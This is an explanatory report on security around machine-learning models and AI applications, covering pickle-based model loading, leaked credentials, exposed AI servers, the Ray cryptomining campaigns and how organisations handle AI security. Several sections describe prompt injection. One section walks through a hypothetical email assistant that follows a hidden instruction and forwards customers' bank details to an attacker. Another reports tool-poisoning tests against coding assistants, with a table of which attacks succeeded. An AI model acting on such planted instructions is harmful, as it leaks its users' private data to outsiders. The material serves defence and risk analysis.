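People kept using pickle even though warnings about it had been public for more than a decade before PyTorch changed its default. Most respondents to the survey in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* recognised the danger in a script with the safety setting off. They also relied on the setting, and their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. For PyTorch's "weights_only" setting, which has a less reassuring name, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0.

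With Keras's safe mode on, only eight of the 53 respondents worried that the model file might run its own code, and half of those eight were cybersecurity specialists. The flaws in Keras justified their concern. People who rely on a secure default without thinking about security are also the least likely to notice when it fails.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for code that mentioned any of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 projects. These numbers overstate the danger, since a flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and the model that came up most often was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. A mention in code also doesn't prove that anyone runs the model.

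The team then analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, leaving out test code. It found no recurring pattern in which the program checked where a model came from or whether someone had altered it. Many programs had conditions before loading a model, but these decided things like whether to download it or use a saved copy.

Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could let the file run code. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard for the developer to switch on, so greater awareness would have helped only if it had led the developer to choose another model or tool. In the other 261, the developer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard.

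Those 261 include programs that call PyTorch's loading function without mentioning "weights_only". The team counts these as unsafe, which is correct for older versions of PyTorch, but from version 2.6 the protection is on unless the developer disables it. The study therefore probably overestimates how many of these programs are unsafe today. The change also shows an advantage of secure defaults over awareness, since a newer version of PyTorch can make the same code much safer even if the developer has learned nothing about security.

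The new default can't help people who don't update. Researchers found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones, even after important security fixes came out. The default also can't stop people who deliberately choose the risky option. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had switched on "trust_remote_code" for a flagged model. Teaching may help these developers more than a default does, if they misunderstand the setting and are not simply in a hurry.

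None of these studies measured whether successful attacks became rarer after PyTorch changed its default. They show that the new default changed how most pickle files load and broke some programs, whereas most requests to convert models to safetensors went unanswered. A fair comparison would also count the libraries that, like Flair, quietly turned the protection off.

### Passwords and keys in public code

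Developers also expose credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services. A stranger with a working key can get into a service even if it requires a login.

In the best-known case in AI research, the cloud security company Wiz reported in September 2023 that Microsoft researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data while sharing image-recognition models on GitHub. Their download link gave access to an entire storage account instead of just the models. The account held backups of two employees' computers, including passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said no customer data was exposed.

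The link also let visitors change files. An attacker could have added malicious code to the models, which were in a pickle-based format, and waited for other researchers to download them. The company had made security training compulsory for its software engineers two decades earlier, but one of its research teams was still able to publish the link.

Wiz later searched for leaks from 50 leading private AI companies on a Forbes list. In its November 2025 *Exposure Report*, Wiz reported that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. Some of the secrets were in places that ordinary scans often miss, including deleted copies of projects and employees' personal repositories. Wiz warned that some of the leaks could have exposed training data or private models.

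The 65 per cent figure needs some caution. Sixty-five per cent of 50 is 32.5, so Wiz probably based the percentage on slightly fewer companies. Wiz also counted a company as leaking if it exposed a single key, whether that key opened a test account or its model weights. Wiz benefits from showing that the problem is widespread, because it sells a product that finds leaked credentials. *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed* (Sukonik and Ghalleb, 2025) promoted that product at a security conference.

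The study doesn't show that AI companies are worse than others. Wiz began its earlier research by assuming that any company with enough code on GitHub has leaked a secret. But the amount of public code doesn't fully explain the leaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*, one organisation with 14 members and no public repositories had leaked secrets, while another with 60 public repositories had leaked none.

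Automated searches for credentials can also produce false alarms, particularly in AI code. Bandit, a tool that Siddiq and colleagues used, reported about 10,000 hard-coded passwords in the custom code on Hugging Face. It flags text as a possible password if the name of the variable that holds it contains "token". In ordinary software a token is often a credential, but in a language model it is a unit of text, so many of the reported passwords were probably not passwords. Wiz's figure is less prone to this error because it covers only secrets that the company had verified.

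The companies' responses may be better evidence of their security culture than the leaks, since one careless employee can publish a key. OODA Loop's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models, responded quickly. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings received no reply. Some of those companies may have fixed the problem without replying, but others may have had nobody assigned to read the warnings.

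## How many AI systems are left open on the internet?

Anyone could reach nearly 268,000 systems running AI software in July 2026, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). The figure comes from Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells the results. The number of these systems an attacker could use is much harder to determine, because a scan can find a service without showing whether its owner meant to expose it.

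### How an internet scan works

Every machine on the internet has a numerical address and about 65,000 numbered ports, which direct incoming messages to the right program. Websites normally use port 80 or 443, while Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, uses port 11434. The older addressing system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a scanner can try them all.

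Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys* how the company does this in two phases. The scanner first sends a short message to a port to see whether anything replies. It then contacts the ports that replied, identifies the kind of service each one runs and records the details. About 10,000 rules match these details to particular products. Censys checks roughly 200 important ports every day, but takes nine months to cover every port.

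Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, added a third step to confirm that they had found a language model. If a machine replied on Ollama's port, they sent a web request and checked for Ollama's standard response. They then requested the list of installed models and counted the machine only if it returned the list. A machine that returns this list to a stranger does not require a login, at least for that request.

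Internet scans usually don't show what an intruder could do. For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys surveyed servers that connect language models to outside tools and recorded the tools each server offered, but never ran them. A tool's name may indicate that it can read files, but not whether those files are important.

Xie and colleagues warn that matching version numbers against lists of known flaws can exaggerate the danger, because some suppliers fix old versions without changing the number.

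Every scan misses some services. Censys estimates that it finds 98% of IPv4 services on the ten busiest ports, but only 62% across all ports. Many websites respond only to requests that include their domain name, so a scanner that has only the IP address will not find them.

Other errors inflate the totals. Durumeric and colleagues checked the records of ZoomEye, a search engine that competes with Censys, and estimated that only 10% were accurate. At two other search engines, more than a third of the records were duplicates. Censys was judging its competitors, but it did so by checking whether the listed services still responded. The team also had to exclude the 0.2% of machines that gave nearly identical replies on more than 20 ports, because their fake services would otherwise have outnumbered the real ones.

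An address often doesn't show who runs a system, because it may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. Some open servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Others are open because it serves their owners' purposes, and it would be wrong to count them as careless mistakes. For example, *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes more than 10,000 servers that relay requests to AI models and hide where the requests came from.

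A system that requires a login is not necessarily safe either. Wiz tested 3,074 exposed installations of LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models from different companies, and found that 294 accepted the sample administrator key (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key*, 2026). A scan that checked only for a login would have classed those 294 as protected.

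### What the largest counts include

The Censys total covers 44 products and rose 63% in nine months, from roughly 164,000 in October 2025. The most common product was n8n, which automates tasks by connecting programs and can include AI agents. Censys found nearly 114,000 n8n installations, and about 77,000 of them ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw. It also found more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people connect to their personal accounts.

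These two products make up almost two thirds of the total, if few machines run both. The total therefore consists mainly of automation tools and personal agents, and some people may use n8n without any AI. It is much weaker evidence about the models that banks or hospitals train themselves. Sabin also notes that the data do not show whether attackers could exploit these systems. The 77,000 outdated n8n installations are better evidence of neglect than the total.

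In an earlier preview, Censys (2026) gave higher totals for 43 tools, rising from about 183,000 addresses to more than 294,000. The growth rate was similar, at 61%, so the trend seems more reliable than either total. Censys has also revised its count of industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids and water supplies. Cybersecurity Dive originally reported 138,000, but Censys later cut the number to 134,000 because some were probably not real, which reduced the growth since 2024 from about 7% to 4%.

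Censys's count of exposed OpenClaw installations almost tripled between January and March 2026. *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that Censys found 21,639 on 31 January by searching for web pages with either of two earlier product names in the title. According to longform.social, Censys found 63,070 on 31 March. The article's claim that exposure fell by about 53% is unreliable because it compares Censys's March count with the 135,000 that another company, SecurityScorecard, found in February.

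By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many users must have changed this default to make the agent easier to reach from other computers.

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a smaller count from September 2026. Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% required HTTP authentication. This does not prove that the other 98% were open to anyone, because many applications send every visitor a normal web page with its own login form, which a test for HTTP authentication alone would miss. Mysterium VPN also sells a privacy service and gains publicity from such findings.

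Xie and colleagues found only one exposed Ollama installation among 281.9 million devices. This does not contradict the larger counts, because the researchers examined a different part of the internet, the one that uses the newer IPv6 addressing system. IPv6 has too many addresses to scan in full, so they searched networks that were likely to contain many active devices and looked for the equipment at the edge of each customer's network. Most of these devices are routers and gateways, which pass traffic along and rarely have the computing power to run a language model.

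People usually run language models on cloud servers or on computers behind the router, so it is surprising that Xie and colleagues found an exposed one at all. They warn against treating their result as evidence that exposed language models are rare.

### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source tool that spreads computing work across a group of machines, known as a cluster. An insurer could use it to train a fraud model on 50 machines at once. Ray has to run whatever code its users submit. In 2023 it had no login, so anyone who could reach its control panel could submit code too.

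Several groups of security researchers reported five flaws in Ray that year. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four but refused to call the fifth, the lack of a login, a vulnerability. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray's security boundary lay outside the cluster, so users had to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster, and anyone inside the boundary already had permission to run code. The company feared that a login would create a "facade of security" and lead people to neglect the network around Ray. It still accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later.

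The argument is consistent, but it depends on users knowing about the boundary and being able to maintain it. Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, found that Ray's deployment guide encouraged users to let the control panel accept connections from every network the machine was on. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo had not known that the panel could accept jobs. Someone who followed the guide on a machine with a public address could expose the whole cluster without realising it.

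The disagreement also made the problem harder to notice. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2023-48022* labels the flaw "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's objection. Oligo found that many automated security checks ignored disputed entries, so a company could run a standard check and receive no warning. Google's database of open-source flaws also left this one out at first.

Attackers were using exposed clusters by September 2023, two months before Anyscale published its argument. In March 2024, Oligo reported finding hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which contained software that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' processors. The machines also held database passwords, keys to OpenAI accounts and tokens for Slack and the payment service Stripe. Some contained Hugging Face tokens that would have let an attacker replace a company's published models with malicious ones.

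The number of exposed Ray systems is uncertain. In *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), Censys found 315 exposed Ray control panels, while Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers. Both could be roughly right, because one control panel can manage many servers. Censys also reported login pages on 77% of the 315 machines. Ray had no login at the time, so these pages presumably belonged to other software, perhaps a gateway the owner had put in front of it.

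Anyscale responded to the attacks with a free tool that checks whether Ray's ports are open to the internet, though the tool could help only those who already suspected a problem. The company cautioned that an open port did not necessarily let strangers in, and that a clean result did not guarantee safety.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that Oligo discovered in November 2025. The attackers submitted ordinary jobs that measured a cluster's computing power, then used Ray's scheduling feature to install mining software on every machine. They used only about 60% of the processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice, and they shut down rivals' mining software. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the attack code.

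Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed, based on data from the search engine Shodan. That is more than Censys had found a month earlier across all the AI products it tracked. They acknowledge that some were honeypots, so the number is not a count of careless owners.

Anyscale added a login to Ray in version 2.52.0, in November 2025, but left it off by default. The security company VulnCheck registered this default as a new vulnerability. The catalogue's organisers withdrew the entry within a week, according to *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). They said it did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the older, disputed entry.

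A different flaw then showed that keeping Ray off the public internet did not always protect it. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could send commands to a copy of Ray on a developer's laptop. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking a label that browsers attach to them, but scripts in Firefox and Safari could change the label. The attacker also had to trick the browser into treating the malicious site and the local copy of Ray as the same site.

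Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2026. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, says a login would also have stopped the attack. Anyscale was still working to turn the login on by default nearly three years after it first defended leaving the login out.

The attackers Anyscale had to deal with were getting into clusters that had no login at all, but the company worried that users would trust a login too much. It was right that a login cannot replace a well-protected network. Still, its paid service already required a login, while users of the free version had to protect their clusters themselves.

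### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model. Within minutes it found a database that anyone could open without a password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Visitors could also run their own commands on it through a web browser.

Wiz found the database by mapping about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and checking them for unusual open ports. Two ports led to ClickHouse, a database that companies in many industries use to analyse logs. Wiz looked at the list of tables and some of the logs but did not attempt more intrusive commands. DeepSeek promptly closed access to the database after Wiz reported the exposure. It is unclear from Wiz's account whether anyone else had copied the data.

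This was a conventional security failure. A count of exposed AI products would probably have missed it because ClickHouse is not AI software. Such counts leave out some of the most damaging mistakes AI companies can make.

### Is AI software worse than other software?

The security company Intruder scanned exposed AI services and described them as "more vulnerable, exposed, and misconfigured than any other software we've ever investigated", according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026). It found publicly accessible chat histories and many products that did not require a login by default. This judgement reflects one company's experience, and a fair comparison would need the same tests on other software of a similar age.

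Some evidence for Intruder's view comes from the products that are spreading fastest. Censys found that exposed installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, grew by 169% in nine months. Langflow had 18 known flaws from 2024 to 2026, including 14 with a severity score above 8 out of 10 and four on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Several of the flaws let an attacker run code without logging in. Exposed LiteLLM installations nearly doubled, and a break-in at one can reveal a company's keys for every AI provider it uses. Popular new products also attract more researchers looking for flaws, which may partly explain the high number of known flaws.

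But ordinary software has the same problems, sometimes on a much larger scale. Developers use .env files to store settings, often including passwords and keys. Mysterium VPN found 12 million addresses that exposed these files, as Security Affairs reports in *12 Million exposed .env files reveal widespread security failures*. That is more than 300 times the number of AI endpoints the company found. Because there are far more ordinary websites than AI systems, the comparison does not show that AI developers are more careful, only that other developers also leave secrets in public.

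The Censys figures also do not reveal whether AI developers are becoming more careless. What matters for that is the share of installations that are exposed:

exposed share = exposed installations / all installations

If the number of installations doubled while the number exposed rose by 63%, the exposed share would have fallen by about 18%. If installations had grown by only 30%, the share would have risen by about 25%. A scanner cannot count installations behind a firewall, so it cannot show whether the share rose or fell. Sales figures for commercial chatbots would not help much, because most of their users never install a server.

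OpenClaw became popular only in early 2026, so its 54,000 control panels may account for about half of the increase that Censys measured. One popular product can therefore raise the total sharply even if developers of other AI systems don't change their behavior.

Exposure can fall even as use grows. Xie and colleagues repeated a 2021 survey of 15 internet providers' networks in India, China and the United States. They found nearly 245 million devices, up from 52.6 million, even though they scanned only part of each network. Meanwhile, the number of exposed web services on port 8080 fell from 3.5 million to 78,000. They think many providers had introduced stricter filtering, which would have protected even customers who never changed a setting.

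## How do teams building on language models handle security?

Most teams rely on the security tools they already have, and these tools are weakest where a language model can take actions. The evidence for this comes mainly from 2026 surveys of security staff, who often don't build the applications themselves. Many builders have no training in either machine learning or security. Only one of the 28 independent agent developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed had a background in security or privacy.

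### What a language model adds to an application

In ordinary software, the developer's instructions are code and the user's input is data. Attackers have long tried to get software to run input as code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and badly written software runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately.

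An application built on a language model typically combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one text, and the model generates its answer from all of it. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) points out that models cannot perfectly distinguish instructions from data. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, secure coding can solve SQL injection, but prompt injection requires continuing risk management.

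An attacker can type instructions directly into the application, for example to make a shop's chatbot ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, document or code comment that the model reads later, and the victim is often the person using the application.

A chatbot that can only write text may give a wrong answer if it follows a hidden instruction. The danger is greater when developers connect the model to tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching files or sending messages. The model writes a request in a set format, and the application carries it out. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one application use tools from many suppliers.

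### One attack through an email assistant

Suppose the insurer gives its claims staff an assistant that can search a mailbox, read messages and send replies. A claims handler asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail. The application fetches the messages and passes them to the model along with the request.

One message comes from a stranger and looks like a question about a cracked windscreen. It also contains an instruction, hidden from the handler, to find messages with bank details and forward them to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, it requests a mailbox search. The application runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is reading. The model then requests that the results be emailed to the outside address, and the application sends them from the handler's account. The model then writes the summary, and the handler notices nothing unusual.

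The attacker did not need a password, because the handler was allowed to read and send all these messages and the insurer's access controls permitted every step. A scanner that checked incoming mail for malicious attachments and links would not have found any.

The insurer could stop the attack at several points. The model might refuse the attacker's instruction, but nobody can rely on that. Other measures work even if the model complies. If the assistant only needs to summarise mail, the developer could leave out the sending tool. If staff also need it to send mail, the application could show them each message and recipient first, or block outside addresses.

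OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, OWASP recommends minimal permissions, filtering, human approval for risky actions and regular testing with simulated attacks. Constant requests make human approval less effective because people start to click "approve" without reading.

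An intruder who stole the handler's login could also give the assistant orders directly, without any prompt injection. If the insurer had also connected the assistant to its claims and payment systems, the intruder might not have to break into each one separately. Training staff to recognise hidden instructions would not prevent this. Giving the assistant only the permissions it needs would reduce the damage from both prompt injection and a stolen login.

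### What do organisations protect first?

The security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI. They launched the survey in July 2026 and published the results in September as the AI Security Decisions Report. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarises the results. Zeltser announced the survey on his own website, so people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond.

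Organisations most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Security features from AI and cloud providers were the next most common, followed by controls built in-house. Products made specifically for AI security were the least common, even though many are on the market.

This order makes sense for conventional security. A company that already manages passwords, patches and network access should apply those controls to its AI systems before buying anything new. But the survey also found that three parts of an AI agent were the least likely to have dedicated controls:

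- the orchestration layer, which connects the model to tools and data
- runtime data, meaning the prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory the agent works from
- the agent's identity, meaning the credentials it uses to act

In the email attack, the hidden instruction arrived as runtime data, the orchestration layer ran the tools, and the agent's credentials gave it access to the mailbox. Respondents also most often named runtime data and agent identities as their biggest worries, so many security staff apparently recognise the weakness. A general tool might protect a part that has no dedicated control, but Zeltser suspects that existing controls have not caught up.

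The head of security or a central security team had primary responsibility for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared responsibility with none in the main role, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet assigned it. Respondents in the last group were about twice as likely as those whose head of security was responsible to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems. But the group was small, perhaps 40 people, and their organisations may simply have started using AI more recently.

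Smaller or narrower surveys also suggest that organisations often have rules before they have checks:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* | Of 113 security chiefs, 66% had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all |
| Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* | 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and 49% could audit every action |
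| Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* | 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review |

The last figure comes from Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and so benefits from drawing attention to the problem. Letting agents act without sign-off is also reasonable for harmless tasks such as sorting messages.

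Staff may not know that their organisation has an AI risk programme. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 57 senior security executives and 536 practitioners. According to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, half of the executives said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of the practitioners. The two groups may have worked at different organisations, which could explain part of the gap.

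### Do security staff worry about prompt injection?

Two surveys from 2026 seem to disagree sharply about how much security specialists worry about prompt injection. In September, the technology publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals and found that only 11% were worried about it. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, surveyed 308 people working on security that summer. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 90% of the security experts in that survey were concerned about prompt injection.

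The difference probably comes from the questions. The Linux Foundation asked how concerned people were about each threat on a long list, and people can easily express concern about every item. O'Reilly's results seem to reflect the risks people considered most important. Someone could be concerned about prompt injection and still rank other problems above it.

Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, reports that 49% of O'Reilly's respondents listed data leaks through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and 49% listed staff who trust unchecked AI output. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly thinks the 11% is too low, and cites a study that found hidden text meant to manipulate AI systems in about 1% of résumés. A criminal could use the same technique to steal data.

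Nearly three in four organisations in O'Reilly's survey had rules for using AI, but fewer than half of the respondents called their organisation's rules comprehensive. At companies with a comprehensive policy, 17% of respondents said staff widely put sensitive data into unapproved tools, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy and a similar share at companies with none. A basic policy may therefore do little. Companies with comprehensive policies may also train and supervise their staff better, which could explain some of their lower figure.

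Loukides (2026) argues in *The State of AI Security*, the article that accompanied the survey, that defenders need new policies, budgets and ways of thinking, and the subtitle also mentions skills gaps. O'Reilly's clearest figure comes from its 2024 survey of more than 1,300 technology professionals, in which 33.9% reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly around new weaknesses such as prompt injection (O'Reilly, 2024). In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) reported that over half of respondents to its survey on technology hiring and skills had gaps in AI security, operations and monitoring. The surveys asked different questions, so the figures don't show whether the shortage has grown.

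None of these results measures what the builders know. O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey* begins by asking whether cybersecurity is part of the respondent's job, and many application developers would answer "no". Security staff can describe the controls they run, but they may not know about an assistant that a marketing team built last week, and they have little direct evidence of whether its developer considered hidden instructions. The surveys of ML practitioners did question builders, but they ran from 2020 to 2022, before these products existed.

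### Coding assistants and security habits

Developers now also use language models to write the applications. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, AI-generated code was the most common AI asset. Fewer than half of the organisations that had it had a dedicated control for it, and almost no respondents named it as their biggest worry. Existing code scanners may be enough for professional developers' code, but employees outside engineering often publish AI-written code without scanning it.

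In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how AI coding assistants affect professional developers. They recruited 15 software engineers, including three ML engineers, between November 2025 and January 2026. They first interviewed each engineer about security and AI tools. Fourteen of the engineers then completed a coding task with Google's Gemini CLI, an assistant that can edit files and run commands. They could add a feature that updates user profiles, start a new project or fix an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The instructions did not mention security.

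None of the 14 participants asked for security in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. (One passage in the paper implies that two did.) Twelve never noticed a security problem that the task didn't mention, and several were satisfied with code that still had one.

One of the two who did was a software engineer checking the assistant's code for updating profiles. The code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by entering that person's ID. The other engineer finished the task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. It responded with a protection the engineer had not considered, against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic.

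Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. The interviews support this to some extent. One ML engineer said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and reported no longer reading code line by line. But the study had no group working without an assistant, so it cannot show how much using one changed developers' behavior. The freelancers whom Naiakshina and colleagues hired in 2019 also neglected security when nobody asked for it, and most of them wrote insecure code without AI.

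The interviews may have reminded participants about security, which would make their omissions more striking, but one engineer said they would not have accepted the same code in their real job. The researchers found no reliable relationship between security performance and whether people had started work before or after AI tools became common. With only two successes, the study could hardly have detected one. The grouping is also doubtful, because three of the six engineers classed as having started before 2022 had only two or three years of experience.

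Some participants took their own precautions. One removed an assistant's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes, and another wrote a configuration file to limit what the assistant would do. Neither participant's employer had provided guidance on these precautions. Bappy and colleagues suggest that assistants should automatically review their own code for security, or ask about security requirements before writing sensitive code. They cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure AI suggestions. Like PyTorch's safer loading, such assistants would protect developers who had forgotten about security.

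### Can attackers turn the assistants against developers?

Coding assistants are also targets because they can often read private files and run commands on a developer's computer. Huang and colleagues tested seven AI development tools in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They used a form of indirect prompt injection called tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The model reads this description to learn how the tool works, but the user may see only the tool's name.

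In one test, the malicious tool appeared only to add two numbers, but its description included instructions for the model to read private configuration files and pass their contents to the tool. The other tests covered attempts to record the user's activity, create a link with a hidden destination, and download and run a script. The researchers ran all the tests on isolated systems with no real credentials.

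| Development tool | Read private files | Record activity | Create deceptive link | Run remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
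| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

Attacks succeeded fully in five of the 28 combinations and partly in seven. All four attacks worked against Cursor, a popular code editor. Huang and colleagues rank Cline among the safest tools because it recognised suspicious instructions and explained the danger, even though it ran the remote script. Both Cline and Cursor ran the script only when someone explicitly told them to, so the result of this test depended partly on the user.

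The results don't fully separate the effects of the tools from those of the models they used. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue kept the files private because they were using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to read them. Cursor ran on its default selection of models. A team that switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose this protection without changing anything else.

Few tools had safeguards that worked regardless of the model. None thoroughly checked tool descriptions before accepting them, and only Cline clearly showed users all the information passed to a tool. The tests did not cover sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the computer. The table is evidence that widely used tools reached developers with very different levels of protection. It is a poor guide to which product to buy today, because the results are a year old and the companies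 have released new versions since.

### Official guidance and the law

The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles apply to developers and to "system operators", the organisations that put an AI system into use. Under the code, both should give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Operators should also log what the system and its users do, and developers should test its security before release.

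Many organisations in the 2026 surveys would probably not meet the British code. Most security chiefs in the IANS survey had not tested their AI systems, and more than half of the organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had not completed a permission review. However, the surveys did not measure compliance, and many respondents may work in countries where the code has no official standing.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding but narrower. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or output, and lists poisoning and evasion among the attacks to guard against. It does not name prompt injection, although a hidden instruction could count as an input designed to make a model make a mistake. The Act treats a system that sets the price of someone's health insurance as high-risk, but usually not an assistant that summarises an insurer's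 email, even if the assistant can reach more private data.

The provider, which is the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is mainly responsible for building a system that meets Article 15. An organisation that only uses a high-risk system has other duties, including following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping logs. A company that builds its own product on a rented model can be the provider of that product, so it cannot assume the model's supplier will meet all the requirements.

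The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them by up to 16 months, so companies need to check which date applies to their systems. Since 2018, the GDPR has required organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security, whatever technology they use. The insurer could therefore break the law by letting its email assistant leak customers' bank details, even if Article 15 never applied to it.

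## Do the leading AI laboratories take their own security seriously?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training new models to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). That is a much larger sacrifice than most companies in the earlier interviews would have accepted. But OpenAI staff had warned for years that managers put speed first. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to the other laboratories.

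### What a thief could take

A thief who copies a laboratory's model weights gets the product of months of training on expensive machines and can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

Research methods include ways of preparing data, settings that made a training run succeed, and records of ideas that failed. A rival who learned them could skip many costly experiments.

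User data includes chatbot conversations, which may mention illnesses or business plans. In July 2024 an outside engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations in plain text, so an intruder on the computer could read them. OpenAI then encrypted them, according to Fortune (2024).

The training systems themselves also need protection, because an intruder there could put a backdoor into every model that the laboratory trains.

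Weights have one advantage for the defender, which is their size. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, making two terabytes in all. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to 10 megabits per second, the time a thief needs is:

time = size / speed = 16 trillion bits / 10 million bits per second = 1.6 million seconds

That is about 18 and a half days, which gives security staff a good chance to notice. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that it used controls on outgoing data, access controls, monitoring and a programme to detect dishonest insiders.

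Limiting outgoing data does little to protect a research method, which may fit on one page or in an employee's memory. The main protection is to restrict who can read it, which hinders research much more than a slow connection does.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for rating how well laboratories protect model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) grades security by the strongest attacker that a laboratory could probably keep out. The table shows the approximate resources assumed for each attacker.

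| Security level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

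RAND advised laboratories to keep model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. It did not think any laboratory could reach security level 5 at the time, or reach it later without help from national security agencies.

The budgets are from 2024 and probably buy much more now, because AI models have made hacking cheaper, as AISI's recent tests suggest. The same defences that let a laboratory stop a $10,000 attack in 2024 may therefore not stop one today.

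No laboratory seems to have published an outside test of where its defences fall on RAND's scale. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by former OpenAI employee Kokotajlo and colleagues about how AI might develop, offers an informed guess. Its fictional leading American laboratory has reached level 2 by early 2026, is working towards level 3 and has barely started on the levels above.

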